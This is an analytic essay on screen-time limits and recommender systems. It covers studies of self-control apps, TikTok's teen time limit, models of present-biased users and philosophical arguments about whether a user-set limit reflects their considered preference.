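Users who have switched a limit off may still want one. Peña-Albert, Ingram and colleagues tested this in *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts* (2026) with Detox, an iPhone app that interrupts people who have been scrolling for too long. Users set how many minutes of continuous use trigger a break and how long the break lasts. Of the 472 people using the app's daily check-in, more than half had switched these breaks off or set the trigger so high that no break ever started.

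In November 2024, the researchers randomly chose 138 of these 252 people and asked them during the check-in whether they wanted to set up the breaks again. They suggested a one-minute break after ten minutes of use. Of those asked, 46 per cent agreed, with no reward for doing so.

Among people who agreed, the app's measure of how often users interacted with the breaks rose from 30 to 59 per cent in the following week, a gain of 36 percentage points relative to people the researchers had not asked. People who refused changed no more than those who had not been asked. Across both groups, asking raised the measure by about 17 points on average.

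So nearly half of these users still wanted a limit after dropping it. Some may have switched it off during a busy week and forgotten, and others may have meant to restore it but never got round to it. A few, though, may have said yes because the app asked, or because a one-minute break is a small thing to agree to. These users also still completed a daily check-in, so they were more committed than those who had deleted the app.

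Neither people's stated goals for screen time nor their reported regret about scrolling was significantly related to whether they agreed, but their earlier settings were. Those who agreed had previously set triggers about a fifth shorter than the others had. Regret alone may therefore be an unreliable sign of a lapse, because users who regret their scrolling equally may differ in whether they want the limit back.

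### TikTok's one-hour prompt

TikTok introduced a one-hour daily limit for users under 18 in 2023 and switched it on by default. A teenager who reaches the limit has to enter a passcode to keep using the app.

The prompt barely reduced the time teenagers spent on the app, according to a complaint Kentucky filed against TikTok in 2024. Citing internal documents, the state alleged that average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. It also alleged that TikTok judged the tool's success by whether media coverage of it improved public trust in the platform, not by how much it reduced teenagers' use. TikTok replied that the complaint quoted selectively from outdated documents and took them out of context.

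If the figures are right, nearly all of the use beyond one hour continued. Teenagers averaged 108.5 minutes a day before the prompt was introduced, so they spent an average of at least 48.5 minutes a day past the hour, and more if some of them never reached it. If everyone had stopped when prompted, average use would have fallen by at least that much. It fell by 1.5 minutes, which is at most about 3 per cent of that amount.

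TikTok had chosen the one-hour limit for all the teenagers, so most of these overrides probably weren't lapses from their own plans. Many teenagers may have thought the limit was badly set, and others may have entered the passcode without thinking. People who used Wellspent could also dismiss its message, but they had set the limit themselves, and their use fell. The low compliance on TikTok is therefore better evidence about limits that companies impose than about soft limits in general.

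The European Commission has also criticised TikTok's tools. In February 2026, it provisionally found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission said that TikTok's time management tools did not seem to help users control their use, because they were "easy to dismiss and introduce limited friction". Parental controls might not work well either, since parents need time and skill to set them up. The Commission based its view on TikTok's internal data and risk assessments, published research and interviews with experts. TikTok rejected the findings as false and said it would challenge them.

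The Commission considers that TikTok needs to change the basic design of its service rather than rely on a firmer time limit alone. For example, TikTok could disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender.

Ease of dismissal is a fault only if users are dismissing the prompt against their own wishes. A count of overrides can't show that, because a user may have a good reason to continue. Data on how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it would help, and the Commission accuses TikTok of disregarding both. A teenager who enters the passcode at two in the morning on a school night, and reopens the app ten minutes after closing it, is more likely to be having trouble stopping than one who enters it at five in the afternoon to finish a video.

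## How a recommender could learn from limits

A platform can record who set a limit, how strict it was and when the user overrode it. In principle, its recommender could learn from these records the way it learns from clicks and viewing time. No published recommender appears to do so. One of the closest is the system in *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), which suggests breaks on the theory that people lose interest when they use an app for too long. It times the breaks to keep users engaged over the long run and doesn't learn from limits they set themselves.

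A recommender that treated limits as data would need a model of why people set them.

### A model of who sets a limit

The scrolling example can supply a simple one. A user loses s by scrolling on an ordinary evening and gains g by scrolling on a valuable one (5 and 10 in the example). Valuable evenings occur with probability q. Let F be 1 if the user expects to scroll on ordinary evenings and 0 if they don't. In the example, F is 1 when β̃ is below 2/3. A hard limit takes effort k to set up and stays on for N evenings, so its value to the user today is

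V = βN[(1 − q)sF − qg] − k

If people never made mistakes, they would set a limit whenever V was above zero. To allow for error, suppose that the chance of setting one is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−V/σ))

The chance is 50 per cent when V is zero and rises towards 100 per cent as the limit becomes more valuable. σ measures how error-prone people are. If σ is very large, the chance stays near 50 per cent whatever the limit is worth.

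The table applies the model to four invented users, with N = 30 and σ = 10.

| User | β | β̃ | q | k | V | Chance of setting a limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-aware, often has good use for the phone | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 20 | −20 | 12% |
| Self-aware, finds the setting hard to reach | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1/5 | 56 | −20 | 12% |
| Partially naive | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 20 | −20 | 12% |
| Time-consistent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 | −20 | 12% |

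A recommender should treat these people differently, because all but the time-consistent user have a self-control problem. But a million users of any one kind would set about 120,000 limits, so more data of the same sort would not help to tell the kinds apart. A smaller loss from scrolling, s, would lower the chance that a user sets a limit in the same way as a higher q or k. Other motives for limits, such as pressure from a partner, would add terms to the formula and make the kinds even harder to tell apart.

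The effort needed to set a limit varies even among apps that offer the same tool. *Available but Not Usable* (2026) reports that setting a uniform daily limit on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok takes four to eight clicks across three to seven screens. Setting different limits for different days takes more steps. A user whose valuable evenings all fall at weekends may therefore settle for a uniform limit or none, and the platform would have no record that they wanted limits that varied by day.

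### Naive and sophisticated planners

Machine-learning researchers were working on a general version of this problem years ago. Their standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's goals from their actions. It usually assumes that people choose what best serves their goals, apart from random slips. A smoker who wants to quit but smokes every day would then look like someone who wants to smoke.

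In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) modeled people as present-biased planners instead of near-perfect choosers. In their example, Alice and Beth are looking for lunch, and both would rather eat at a vegetarian cafe than at a donut store. Alice is naive, so she takes the shortest route to the cafe, which passes the donut store, and goes in for a donut. Beth is sophisticated, so she foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the store. Her detour works like a hard limit, because she accepts some inconvenience to put the tempting option out of reach.

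Their program considers many possible people, each with their own preferences, beliefs, discounting and error rate, and calculates how well each would explain the observed path. In one test, it was given three trips by the same person, two ending at the donut store and one at the cafe. It still assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the cafe. A program that ruled out time inconsistency would have inferred a taste for donuts and treated the cafe trip as noise. Similarly, a recommender could give more weight to one evening when a user goes out of their way to avoid an app than to several evenings of scrolling.

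But 0.59 is not much better than even odds. When Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, 54 per cent, give or take 7 points, thought the person preferred the cafe. A single detour was even more ambiguous, because Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. When people knew nothing about her beforehand, both they and the program rated mistaken beliefs or simple preferences as more likely than an attempt to avoid temptation.

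Later work showed that some of this ambiguity is permanent. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong) argues that we cannot determine what someone wants by watching what they do if we don't know how rational they are. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers people whose discounting makes them change their plans. It proves that an algorithm generally cannot learn enough about such a person's preferences to work out what would be best for them, even with unlimited observations and a correct model of how they discount.

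Both results concern what an algorithm can learn from behavior alone. A recommender can also ask questions or change the situation. Skalse and Abate mention earlier work on people with standard discounting, in which combining observations from several environments reduced the ambiguity.

### Signals that tell users apart

Users' forecasts of their own scrolling would distinguish most of the users in the table. Suppose the app asks each user in the morning whether they will scroll that evening, and the evening turns out to be ordinary. The partially naive user says no but scrolls, the time-consistent user says no and doesn't scroll, and both self-aware users say yes and scroll. Wrong forecasts could also come from the kind of optimism that Breig and colleagues described.

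There is some evidence that regret about social media use depends more on people's intentions than on how long they spend. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, collected ratings of 1,445 social media sessions from 21 people over a week. The gap between how long people had meant to spend and how long they thought they had spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did. Accounting for this gap halved the apparent effect of length. People also regretted sessions more at night and after using a productivity app, when they presumably had something better to do.

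But these participants reported the gap after the session, and someone who regrets an hour of scrolling may be more likely to remember having planned ten minutes. A forecast made beforehand would avoid this problem. Ahmed and colleagues also tried to predict regret before a session began, using the time of day, recent app use and similar data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.73, or 0.74 with smartwatch readings. They were good enough to use for only 5 of the 19 people with adequate watch data.

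Next-day ratings would help classify overrides. If a user is regularly glad to have overridden a limit, the recommender should raise its estimate of q.

Randomised prompts could separate the two self-aware users, who give the same forecasts. Suppose the platform offers randomly chosen people a hard limit that takes no effort to set up, so that k is zero. The user who couldn't easily reach the setting now accepts 97 per cent of the time. The limit is worth nothing to the other three, so they accept half the time. If the platform instead offers a soft limit that takes 2 units of hassle to dismiss, the user who often has good use for the phone accepts 99 per cent of the time, while the partially naive and time-consistent users still accept half the time.

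The platform needs to choose at random whom to prompt. If it prompted only people who had just scrolled for two hours, it could not separate the effect of the prompt from the habits of heavy users. Even with random selection, each offer yields only a yes or a no, not the person's probability of accepting. The platform would learn quickly how groups of users respond, but it would have to repeat the offer many times to classify one person.

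### The same choice under two designs

Users may accept a limit that takes no effort even if they gain nothing from it, so what a platform can learn from limits depends on how it offers them.

In this invented example, 40 per cent of an app's users have a self-control problem. If the option to set a time limit is buried in a menu, 3 per cent of users with the problem and 1 per cent of the others set one. If the app guides everyone through the set-up, 95 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second do.

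Before seeing what a user does, the recommender should put the probability of a problem at 0.4. If the user finds the buried setting and sets a limit, Bayes' rule raises the probability to

(0.4 × 0.03) ÷ (0.4 × 0.03 + 0.6 × 0.01) = 0.67

The table gives the results for both designs, with the number of people in each position out of 1,000 users.

| Design | The user's choice | Users with a problem | Users without | Probability of a problem |
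| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buried setting | Sets a limit | 12 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Buried setting | Doesn't set one | 388 | 594 | 0.395 |
| Guided set-up | Sets a limit | 380 | 480 | 0.44 |
| Guided set-up | Refuses | 20 | 120 | 0.14 |

With the buried setting, a limit is strong evidence of a problem, but the recommender gets this evidence about only 18 people in 1,000. The absence of a limit barely changes the estimate, because almost nobody sets one. With guided set-up, the recommender learns a lot from a refusal but little from a limit.

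So setting a limit indicates different things under different designs, and a recommender that ignores the design will make large mistakes. Suppose it learns from the buried setting that a person who sets a limit has a 0.67 probability of having a problem, and the company then introduces guided set-up. If the recommender applies the old figure to all 860 people who accept, it will predict that about 573 of them have a problem, when only 380 do. To avoid this, the platform has to store how it offered each limit along with the limit itself, including any default, prompt or change to the menu.

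The recommender also can't learn the real equivalents of the 3 and 1 per cent by counting limits. It would need a separate measure of self-control problems for a random sample of users, such as the behavior change premium or the gap between forecast and actual use. The two shares could be far apart or nearly equal. Choosing commitment was clearly linked to putting off work at Berkeley, but barely linked to self-awareness at the gym. If phone limits resemble the gym contracts, even a limit that takes effort to set would leave the estimate close to 0.4.

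### What a time cap leaves out

Even if a screen-time limit correctly indicates that a user wants to spend less time on the app, it doesn't identify which videos the recommender should stop showing. A user might set the same 30-minute cap whether they regret watching pranks, political arguments or everything they see after midnight.

Many people care more about what they watch than how long they watch. *SwitchTube* reports a survey of 606 American YouTube users, who named 817 changes they wanted to make. Of these goals, 37 per cent were to spend less time on YouTube, 28 per cent were to watch more of some kind of video, most often educational ones, and 23 per cent were to watch less of some kind. The screen-time tools built into phones address only about 40 per cent of the goals. Many people who felt in control of their time on YouTube still wanted something to change.

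Regret also depends on how people came across a post. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) found that participants tended to regret content an algorithm had recommended more than content they had subscribed to or searched for. They rarely regretted talking to people they knew. A limit on the whole app restricts all of these equally.

A recommender might use what people with limits watch to infer which videos lead people to set them. But heavy users probably see more of everything and may also be more likely to set limits. If cooking videos are popular with heavy users, the recommender could wrongly attribute their limits to those videos and demote the part of the feed those users like best.

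#### Filling the permitted time

A bigger danger is that the recommender keeps optimizing for its old goal within the cap. Imagine a user who spends an hour on an app each evening, half on short clips and half on tutorials. Each minute of clips leaves them 1 unit worse off and each minute of tutorials leaves them 1 unit better off, so the hour leaves them no better or worse off overall. The app earns more per minute from clips, so it shows those first and switches to tutorials after half an hour, when the user has tired of clips.

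The user now sets a hard limit of 30 minutes. A recommender that maximises earnings will fill the whole half hour with clips. Screen time halves and the limit holds every night, but the value of the evening drops from 0 to −30. If the recommender had removed the clips instead, the value would have risen to 30. The platform's usage figures would be the same in both cases.

If the limit is soft, some videos will make people more likely to tap "Ignore Limit", and training a recommender to maximise total viewing will favor showing those videos as the limit approaches. This can happen even if the recommender has no concept of a limit, because it only needs data in which certain videos at minute 29 lead to more viewing afterwards.

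#### A sleep reminder that kept people up

No experiment has tested these responses to user-set limits, but *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a wellbeing campaign that went wrong in a similar way. Between 1 and 5 a.m., a large short-video platform tried to reduce use by making randomly chosen users more likely to see videos of celebrities telling them to get some rest.

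During the campaign week, these users' late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and their overall use by 2.18 per cent. Use remained higher for several weeks afterwards. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have watched. The reminders revealed this demand, so the recommender offered more related videos.

The reminders were entertaining, so an ordinary limit screen would probably not have the same immediate effect. The lasting increase is more relevant, because the recommender learned from how people responded to the reminders without accounting for the reminders' purpose. If a platform randomises its offers of limits, it should keep the resulting clicks and viewing out of the recommender's ordinary training data, or at least label them. It should also continue measuring after the offers stop.

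### Ratings as a guide to what people regret

Recommenders can learn more about individual items by asking for ratings. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) shows how ratings and choices together could separate an item's lasting value, or enrichment, from its immediate appeal, or temptation. The paper assumes that both affect choices and ratings, but that enrichment counts for more in ratings because people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it.

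Suppose enrichment has a weight of 1/4 in choices and 3/4 in ratings, and temptation has the remaining weight in each. A documentary scores 8 for enrichment and 2 for temptation, while a prank video scores 2 for enrichment and 10 for temptation.

| Item | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Prank video | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

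The user picks the prank video but rates the documentary more highly. Given the weights, a recommender could calculate enrichment from the two scores as (3 × rating score − choice score) ÷ 2. In practice, it also has to estimate the weights, and the method fails if people rate as impulsively as they choose.

In this model, an extra recommendation can do harm. The user may watch the documentary if the app offers nothing else, but won't if the prank video appears beside it. Offering only worthwhile videos can fail too, because the user may leave for something more tempting and less worthwhile. Anwar and colleagues therefore choose each item by weighing its enrichment against the chance that the user will pick it over anything else they could do.

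In simulations, this approach gave users more enrichment than recommenders based only on clicks or only on ratings. The evidence is limited because most of the users were artificial, and a test with real film ratings still relied on simulated clicks. Anwar and colleagues also say the model suits services like YouTube and Netflix better than Instagram, where people see nearly every item the app serves them.

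#### Surveys in working recommenders

Two large video platforms already use survey answers to rank videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks people how well a video matches their interests. When the old rules identified a video as a match, they were right 48.3 per cent of the time, compared with 63.2 per cent for a model trained on the answers. In tests on more than 10 million users, adding the model to the ranking system raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4 per cent and cut low ones by 6.84 per cent. Total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent.

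*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Kuaishou asked viewers whether they were satisfied with a video. The app showed the question on about 0.5 per cent of views, and viewers clicked on it fewer than 2 per cent of those times, so at most about one view in 10,000 yielded an answer. Because so few answers would have little influence in ordinary training, Li and colleagues gave them a separate part of the model and used its output to adjust the main ranking. In a week-long test in two parts of the app, dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7 and 1.1 per cent, while watch time rose by about half a per cent in both.

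These results show that a platform can use sparse statements of preference at scale. But neither question measures regret. A video can match someone's interests perfectly and still keep them up later than they wanted. Kuaishou also asks during the video, so present bias may affect the answer as much as the decision to watch. Both systems increased use, which is fine for people who were happy with their viewing time but could be unwelcome to those trying to cut back.

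Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*, ask people whether they intend to come back for similar content. This question at least covers more than the present moment, but a self-aware user who regrets a series may still fully intend to watch the next episode. For this purpose, it would be more useful to ask whether they were glad they watched.

### Controls that say more than a timer

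Users can also tell a recommender directly what they want. Facebook has buttons for seeing more or less of a kind of post, and Meta reports that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see fewer like it. A recommender that counted only likes would wrongly treat those likes as requests for more.

Without such a button, people have to teach the recommender by refusing what it offers. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who decide deliberately whether to start a video but stay with it on impulse. Suppose a tempting video holds someone for 10 minutes and a more worthwhile one for 4. A recommender that maximises viewing time will keep offering the tempting video until the user turns it down more than 60 per cent of the time, because it then averages less than 4 minutes per offer. The user gives up some enjoyment with each refusal,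 so the effort is worth it only for people who look far enough ahead.

Shirali shows that a signal requiring a little effort, such as an extra click on a button with no other benefit, can make this much easier. Setting a limit also takes clicks, but the limit applies to a whole app, so it doesn't identify the video the user would have refused.

A control that changes the feed is more specific than a time limit. *SwitchTube* gave 46 people an app for watching YouTube in which they could switch between a mode built around search and one built around recommendations. They used this app for a week and each mode alone for a week. With the switch, they felt more in control, were more satisfied and found their viewing closer to their goals. The recommendations-only version was easy to beat, because the researchers had deliberately made it distracting by adding the word "viral" to every search. Still,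 a recommender could learn from each switch whether the user wanted suggestions at that moment, which it cannot learn from a daily total of minutes.

People can describe their wishes in more detail, but recommenders don't always make good use of the descriptions. In *CTRL-Rec* (2025), 19 users of the film site Letterboxd typed what they wanted in ordinary language. With these controls, the share of recommended films they had already seen fell from 15 to 5 per cent. The share they said they were interested in rose from 14 to 16 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that people expressed preferences in interviews that they had not thought to write down, but did not prefer the resulting feeds. The interviews collected more wishes but did not establish which mattered most.

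For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 young adults to arrange a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants found the feeds they had made more satisfying and higher in quality than one designed to maximize engagement. But the researchers had selected people whose stated preferences differed from their behavior, and choosing news for somebody else involves no temptation.

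#### Combining limits with ratings

Limits could still provide information that ratings of individual videos do not, about how worthwhile a user's alternatives to the app are. The recommender that Anwar and colleagues propose needs this information, and they suggest collecting it with short surveys. A self-aware user who caps an app at 30 minutes on weekdays probably expects to have something better to do after that. In their example of a student who should be revising for an exam, the best strategy is to recommend something too dull to compete with the revision, or nothing at all.

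A recommender could therefore use ratings to choose what to show before the limit, and use the limit to decide when to make the feed less tempting. Nobody has tested this combination. A platform could test it by offering limits to everyone in the same way, randomly varying whether the recommender uses them, and asking people the next day how they feel about the time they spent.

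## Whether a recommender should treat a limit as the user's considered preference

On Sunday, a user caps a video app at 30 minutes a day. On Tuesday evening they reach the cap, override it and watch for another hour. The app's recommender now has two conflicting choices by the same person.

The company that runs the app can enforce a user's 30-minute limit without treating it as the truth about what the user values, or the reverse. To enforce it, the app stops the feed after 30 minutes and sends no notifications to bring the user back that evening. If the company treats the limit as what the user values, the recommender counts every minute after the thirtieth as making the user worse off.

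### Obeying without believing

A waiter who is asked not to bring the dessert menu can comply without deciding whether the diner likes dessert, because the request is reason enough. In *The Significance of Choice*, Scanlon (1986) begins by observing that we judge an outcome differently when it came from someone's own choice. People want outcomes to depend on their choices partly because they usually know what they will like, but also because others then treat them as competent adults. The second reason holds even when they choose badly.

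A user's consent can therefore justify obeying a limit even when the limit is weak evidence about that user. In the invented app with guided set-up, knowing that someone had set a limit raised the probability that they had a self-control problem only from 0.40 to 0.44. The recommender should hardly change its estimates for people who set a limit, but the app should still stop the feed for all of them.

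Someone who sets a 30-minute cap, though, has only asked the app to stop after 30 minutes. That request doesn't give the company consent to rank videos differently at minute ten, or to put the user on a list of people with poor self-control and sell it to advertisers. A company that wants to learn from limits should ask for separate permission, however accurate its inferences are.

A user can agree to a limit and still not benefit from it. The gym members who accepted penalty contracts, for example, ended up worse off on average. If the company switched the limit on by default, the user may never have agreed to it.

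Another difficulty is that people can usually withdraw consent, and the user seems to have done so on Tuesday. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, points out that the law does not enforce promises to oneself, because the recipient can always release the person who made the promise. But people sometimes need others to ignore their protests. Schelling recalls a film of *Moby Dick* in which the crew hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg, and Ahab begs them to stop.

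A user who chooses a hard limit is asking the company to disregard any later request for more time. If they choose a soft limit instead, they are agreeing in advance that they can override it, so an app that lets them do so is following both their earlier and later instructions. This reasoning works only if the app offered both kinds, because a user who could set only a soft limit hasn't shown that they wanted an easy way out.

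### Reasons to side with Sunday

If the company also wants to know what the user values, it has to ask whether the limit they set on Sunday deserves more weight than their choice on Tuesday. On Sunday, the user had no video in front of them. They went to some trouble to set the limit and gave up part of their freedom, which people rarely do on a whim. They were also deciding only about their own future, not imposing their views on anyone else.

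Schelling (1980), in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, observed that more people quit smoking at New Year than at any other time, and that January is also a month for relapses. He asked why people find it so hard to do things like turn off the television. He thought that, for some purposes, we should treat a person as several selves who want different things and take turns being in charge. The self in charge on Sunday can plan against the one in charge on Tuesday, but this tactical advantage doesn't make Sunday's self right about what the person should do.

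Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* offers a reason to think that a limit is the user's considered preference. Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting a particular desire to guide what one does. His unwilling addict craves a drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. When the addict takes the drug, he acts on his strongest desire, yet Frankfurt thinks that a force he doesn't identify with has moved him. On this view, a user who sets a limit doesn't want their urge to scroll to guide what they do.

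However, people can set limits without any such second-order desire. The user may just want to be rested for work on Wednesday. They may also have a second-order desire on Tuesday, if they like being the sort of person who drops a plan when a friend turns up. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are just more desires, so being second-order doesn't explain why they should take priority.

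Frankfurt answered that someone can commit to one of two conflicting desires so decisively that there is no point in asking whether they also want to want it. A user who has restored a limit three times after dropping it seems committed in this way, while one who entered a number because a set-up screen prompted them to may not be.

Economists often favor the user's Sunday preference too, under what they call the long-run criterion. They judge a person's welfare by the usual formula but with β set to 1, which leaves only ordinary discounting. In the scrolling example, an ordinary evening is then worth 10 − 15 = −5, just as the user thought the day before. Allcott and colleagues used a similar standard when they estimated the welfare loss from overuse. Judged by what people wanted in the moment, the same hours would have counted as a gain.

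### What choices alone can settle

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, asked how much economists can conclude about what is better for a person without deciding which of that person's conflicting choices to trust. They call one option unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, and they count choices made at different times equally. If a user would choose on Sunday to stop and on Tuesday to carry on, then neither option is unambiguously better by this definition.

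For sophisticated people who fit the β model, Bernheim and Rangel turn this into a test. With three periods, option A is unambiguously better than option B if the first of these sums for A is larger than the second for B:

W = u₁ + βδu₂ + (βδ)²u₃

U = u₁ + β(δu₂ + δ²u₃)

U is the user's own valuation in the first period. W discounts later periods more heavily, applying β again for each further period of delay.

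Neither option passes in the scrolling example, where β is 0.6, δ is 1, scrolling brings 10 units in the evening, and stopping preserves 15 units the next day. Stopping fails because its W of 0.36 × 15 = 5.4 is less than scrolling's U of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Scrolling fails because its W of 6 is less than stopping's U of 0.6 × 15 = 9.

Stopping would pass the test only if the harm were greater than 16.7, but then the user would stop in the evening without help. So in this example the test supports the limit only when the user doesn't need it. On a valuable evening, scrolling brings 25 units and passes easily (15 against 9).

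Bernheim and Rangel describe how people might decide between a user's earlier and later choices. Some would trust the earlier choice because the user made it away from the temptation. Others would trust the later one because they think people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them, and intellectualise it too much from a distance. We can't tell from the pattern of choices which view is right.

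Bernheim and Rangel reject solutions that let users choose which of their own choices should count, as they might by setting a limit. The user has to make that choice before the temptation arrives, so it can't impartially settle whether choices made in advance deserve more weight. Asking the user which choice should settle the matter raises the same problem again. Watson's objection to Frankfurt has a similar structure. If it holds, no number of limits, however strict or costly, can establish that the user was right on Sunday and wrong on Tuesday.

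#### Choices that deserve less weight

Bernheim and Rangel do allow economists to set some choices aside, such as those in which people misunderstood or overlooked their options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right, and no one would infer from this that they want to be hit by a car. Bernheim and Rangel make a similar argument about addictive drugs. Repeated use disrupts how the brain forecasts rewards when users see something they associate with the drug, so Bernheim and Rangel suggest relying on choices made in other conditions, such as precommitments.

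Some phone use may be similar, since a user who opens an app out of habit, before deciding anything, has hardly made a choice that deserves respect. But an economist who disregards a choice on these grounds needs evidence about that kind of choice, and evidence about addictive drugs doesn't automatically apply to phones. If the user read the limit screen on Tuesday, thought about it and carried on, they made a deliberate choice, unlike a pedestrian who looks the wrong way.

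Bernheim and Rangel also give a partial defense of the long-run criterion. It counts only choices in which a person settles a whole plan at once, rather than in stages. People at later dates may also care about what happened earlier, but we can't observe those preferences because nobody can choose the past. If the best plan must remain best whatever those preferences are, it is the plan the person favored at the start. When the first period is short, this gives much the same result as the long-run criterion.

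The defence supports the user's choice on Sunday only if we decide that the plan starts then. Bernheim and Rangel add that in later periods, other plans also count as best among those still open. The defence is therefore a better reason for a company to offer limits in advance than to enforce one on Tuesday against the user's wishes.

### Whether a considered preference exists

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt that there is a consistent preference to find. Many behavioral economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. According to Infante and colleagues, they picture a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that keeps it from getting what it wants. These economists take the inner agent's rationality for granted and don't explain how it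 thinks.

One of their examples gives a reason to doubt choices made in advance. In a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers choosing free snacks for the following week were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. This was true even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day.

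All these workers were choosing a week ahead, but their choices still depended on how they felt at the time. Similarly, a user might set a 30-minute cap on Sunday evening, when they regret a wasted weekend, but a 90-minute cap on Saturday morning, when they feel content. Infante and colleagues say the inconsistency in the snack choices doesn't show which choice is more rational, and the same applies to the caps.

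People can also plan badly for simpler reasons. The user may have picked 30 minutes because it sounded responsible or because a partner suggested it. On Sunday they didn't know what would happen on Tuesday, and they may have forgotten how long a dull evening can feel.

Asking the user on Wednesday whether they were glad they carried on isn't a neutral test either. Infante and colleagues point out that people's judgments of their own happiness depend on what they are thinking about.

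#### The reply from coherence

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. People who overpay for identical energy because the tariffs are confusing would surely rather pay less. Scrolling and stopping have no such obvious ranking. Infante and colleagues give the example of choosing between an apple and a Mars bar, and say that a small child who wants the chocolate isn't making a mistake, even if a parent has good reason to refuse.

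*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a defence that needs no inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which is roughly how well a person reasons, from structural rationality, which is roughly whether their attitudes fit together. We can say that a person's preferences conflict, and ask which ones would fit together, without imagining a perfect reasoner inside them.

This is a good answer to the complaint about psychology. A user who wants to watch until one in the morning, get up at six and sleep for eight hours can't do all three, whatever their psychology. But coherence alone doesn't favor the 30-minute cap, because the user could make these wishes consistent by scrolling less, getting up later or accepting less sleep.

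The critics are therefore right that a recommender can't simply treat a limit as the user's true preference. But their arguments apply equally to the usual alternative, maximising viewing time, which treats the user's choice to keep watching as the true preference. Nobody has shown that it is. The limit is still useful evidence that the user has conflicting wishes, and a recommender that ignores it loses that evidence.

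### Five rules for Tuesday evening

A company still needs a rule for what its app does when the user reaches the cap on Tuesday. Suppose that carrying on past the cap brings the same pleasure and harm as scrolling did in the earlier example, that the user's β is again 0.6, and that a fifth of their evenings are valuable. If the app makes them wait before an override, the wait lowers their welfare by half a unit. As before, assume the wait is long enough for them to judge the evening as they would in advance.

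The table compares three rules by their average value per evening. One column uses the user's judgment on Sunday, and the other uses their judgment in the evening, when they reach the cap.

| Rule | Ordinary evening | Valuable evening | Average, judged on Sunday | Average, judged at the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict enforcement | Stops | Stops | 0 | 0 |
| Immediate override | Carries on | Carries on | −2 | +4 |
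| Override after a delay | Stops | Waits, then carries on | +1.9 | +1.1 |

Strictly enforcing a limit is wrong on evenings when extra screen time would be valuable to the user. Suppose a user sets a limit on Sunday, and an old friend happens to be online on Tuesday. The app would block time with that friend, which the user wants now and would have allowed on Sunday if they had known. Someone who deliberately chose a hard limit has accepted that risk. For anyone else, the app would be treating the limit as more binding than the user asked for.

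**Immediate override** goes wrong on ordinary evenings. Of the three rules, it best serves what the user wants on Tuesday evening, but given what they wanted on Sunday, they might as well not have set a cap. A company that offers only this rule has in effect decided that the user's later choice should always override the earlier one.

**An override after a delay** beats strict enforcement by both standards, so in this example a company could prefer it without deciding which self has authority. But it relies on temptation fading during the wait, and results from the main experiment on different delays are not yet available. If the temptation lasts, the user waits and then carries on every evening, and the average on Sunday's standard falls to −2.5, which is worse than with no cap. The delay also holds up people with an urgent reason to use the app.

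Periodic reconfirmation means asking the user, perhaps every Sunday, whether they still want the cap. This would catch a limit that was too tight or forgotten, but the app would still need a rule for the days between check-ins. Each check-in would also reach the user equally far from temptation, and perhaps in the same remorseful mood, so a dozen identical answers would not prove that the cap was right. Asking at the moment of use has the opposite problem, because temptation may sway the answer. HabitLab's users mostly chose no intervention when they arrived at a site.

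The app could instead ask at different times. If the user gives the same answer on Saturday morning, Sunday evening and Tuesday lunchtime, the recommender has more reason to rely on it. If the answers depend on the time of day, the recommender should not treat any one of them as settled.

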